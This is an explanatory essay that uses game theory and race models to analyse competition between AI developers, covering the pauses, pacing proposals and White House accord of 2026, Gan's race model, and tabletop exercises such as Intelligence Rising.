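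The model also assumes that one team wins everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead uses a race with many rounds. In each round, developers who follow safety procedures spend more and advance more slowly, while those who ignore them risk a setback that affects only themselves. Developers can respond to what their rivals have done, but this version leaves out the shared loss from a disaster.

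Researchers have since had people play such a race in pairs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just the players' taste for risk. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model calculate their best choice, whereas these players also reacted to what happened during the race. A policy that lowers the expected reward for racing might therefore do little if a developer sees a rival pull ahead and panics.

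### How players change the game

Chess players gain nothing by announcing a move in advance, because the opponent can only use the information against them. In games with shared losses, a player can benefit from giving up a choice. Schelling studied such strategic moves, which change what others expect, often by limiting the player's own options. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both drivers do it, they crash.

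A binding public promise to slow down works differently in each of the three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival races and the company that made the promise gets its worst result. In Chicken, the rival also races, though the company at least avoids a crash. In the Stag Hunt, the rival slows down too, and both get their best result. Whether a unilateral pause is naive or effective therefore depends on which game the company is in.

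Treaties and laws can change the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a company gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability d and it then loses F points, the company does better on average by not racing when d × F is greater than 1. A four-point penalty is enough if inspectors catch more than a quarter of violations. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be over 20 points.

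Companies could also share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose a company that races alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to hand 1.5 of its points to the slower one. If its rival slows down, a company now gets 2.5 points for racing instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets for slowing down too. If its rival races, it gets 2.5 for slowing down, which is more than the 2 it gets for racing. Each company therefore does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. But the promise is useful only if the winner can't break it, and it might be hard to enforce a contract against a company that had won a race to build extremely powerful AI.

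### The pauses and promises of 2026

OpenAI slowed down before any agreement existed. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, Axios reported, and paused work with its most capable models again in September after another incident. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Racing drivers obey the flag partly because officials punish those who don't, but AI companies, as Siegler noted, had no formal agreement to slow down.

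In the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, no company would pause alone. OpenAI's pauses suggest that an unsafe system can hurt its developer well before the race ends, a possibility the payoff table leaves out. The pauses are weak evidence that companies will give up a lead to protect everyone else.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

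1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei called this step the key to checking any promise about pace, and compared it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the inspection calculation, evaluators raise d. The second step needs governments partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, and warned that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement.

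Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours, and the news agency ANI reported that he promised to match the commitment on evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. If the companies were in a Stag Hunt and believed each other, these endorsements could have been enough to get them all to slow down.

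On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then signed a written agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord contains nothing about pace. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is voluntary and that the president described the approach as "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

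### A model of the accord

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tests the accord in a mathematical model of a race between AI companies. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company destroys the future profits of all of them.

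A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by enough. For N competing companies, Gan derives the required reduction as

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly rate at which companies discount later profits, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term contains N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three companies and Gan's numbers, the sum is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A rule that slowed all three together would be worth accepting for a reduction of only 0.25%, because nobody would lose ground to a rival.

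| Policy | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common pace | not reported | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

When one company slows down, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, so one company's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. The accord doesn't slow the race in the model because each company can still choose its speed. Audits could still help by increasing safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would race harder.

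Gan also finds that companies would slow down to the common pace if each immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities. This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, which models what companies know about their rivals' progress. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry, but hurrying can't produce a lead if the rival receives every discovery as soon as it is made. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late and incompletely, and that publication would also help foreign competitors, which the model omits.

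The exact figures are not very reliable, because Gan took the 75% risk from another group's scenario and set κ so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The more robust finding is that an agreement on audits is a different policy from an agreement on speed, since companies can fully comply with an audit agreement while racing.

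### Asking for a law

By late November, OpenAI and Google had both released new models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*. The releases don't prove that either company broke its word, since Amodei had said that pacing doesn't mean halting progress. But outsiders had no agreed way to measure the pace. OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and published its own record.

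On 30 November, Amodei asked for binding rules, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a reposted Axios article). Among other things, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the article reported, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. However, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Californian plan for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, and a revised bill in Congress.

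Anthropic again took some steps alone. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and set a 14-day wait before using a new model for research on the next one's capabilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, which makes it a clearer case of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. But smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says he presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Schelling thought a commitment was effective because the player couldn't easily take it back, which isn't true of these measures.

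In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another way of changing the payoffs, a "Race to the Top" in which a company makes safe practices attractive so that rivals copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety standards it offers are still far too low. Amodei's mechanism could explain why companies adopt cheap or popular safeguards, but it is much less likely to make them give up a lead.

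David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that Amodei wants rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't. Amodei's plan partly answers this objection because it would apply only to the leading developers. But Sacks has a point about who writes the rules. The companies most involved in this debate would benefit from some rules and lose from others, and unlike chess players in a tournament, they can try to influence which rules are adopted.

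The events of 2026 look more like a Prisoner's Dilemma than a Stag Hunt that mutual assurances had solved. Amodei argues that one company's failure to comply could endanger the public, which is why he no longer thinks voluntary action is enough. But companies may also ask for laws because they distrust each other's promises, which would be reasonable in a Stag Hunt too. One test would be to have evaluators confirm that every company had slowed down. Each company would then still be tempted to speed up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in a Stag Hunt.

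### Games with an umpire

Payoff tables list every move in advance, so players can't introduce a spy, a blockade or a new kind of treaty. Tabletop exercises allow such moves because people play the companies and governments, and an umpire decides what happens when someone tries something unexpected.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Players usually form four teams, two representing states such as the United States and China and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words and keep secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. The umpire, called a facilitator, then works out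 the results using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power. The rules define victory for individual teams as well as losses that all teams share.

The companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games.

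Cooperation was difficult and usually came from above, for example when a government took over its companies or formed a partnership with them. Even after an agreement to slow down, trust was hard to build and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The organisers say running the games made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI.

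These findings are useful as a list of ways an agreement might fail, and players can discover moves the designers never considered. But they are weak evidence about how often such failures would happen in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper, and they warn that this could steer the stories. They also exchanged lessons between sessions, so their impressions aren't independent, and they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

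The players were an unusual group too. At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to do so, and many players came from communities already concerned about AI risk. Such players know the subject, but they may start a race because they expect one. They also did not risk losing a real company, election or war.

More sessions wouldn't remove these problems. Suppose 40 of 43 games had ended in a race. The true rate for games of this kind would probably lie between about 81% and 98%, but only for similar players under the same rules and umpires. If the umpires overestimated how much speed a company gains by neglecting safety, all 43 games would contain the same error. Repetition is more useful for comparisons. Organisers could randomly assign groups to play with or without inspectors and see whether agreements last longer when teams can check each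 other. The result would still depend on the umpires' assumptions about how well inspection works.

Using language models as players would make thousands of runs cheap, but they don't behave like human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a race similar to the earlier one with people. In its two-player version, a company that develops safely receives 1.0 in a round if its rival is also safe and 0.6 if it isn't. An unsafe company receives 2.4 or 2.0 in the same two cases. Unsafe work also brings more progress towards the final prize, but increases the risk of a setback. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did, and people varied more. Many simulated races could therefore show precisely how language models play the game and still be a poor guide to how executives and presidents would.
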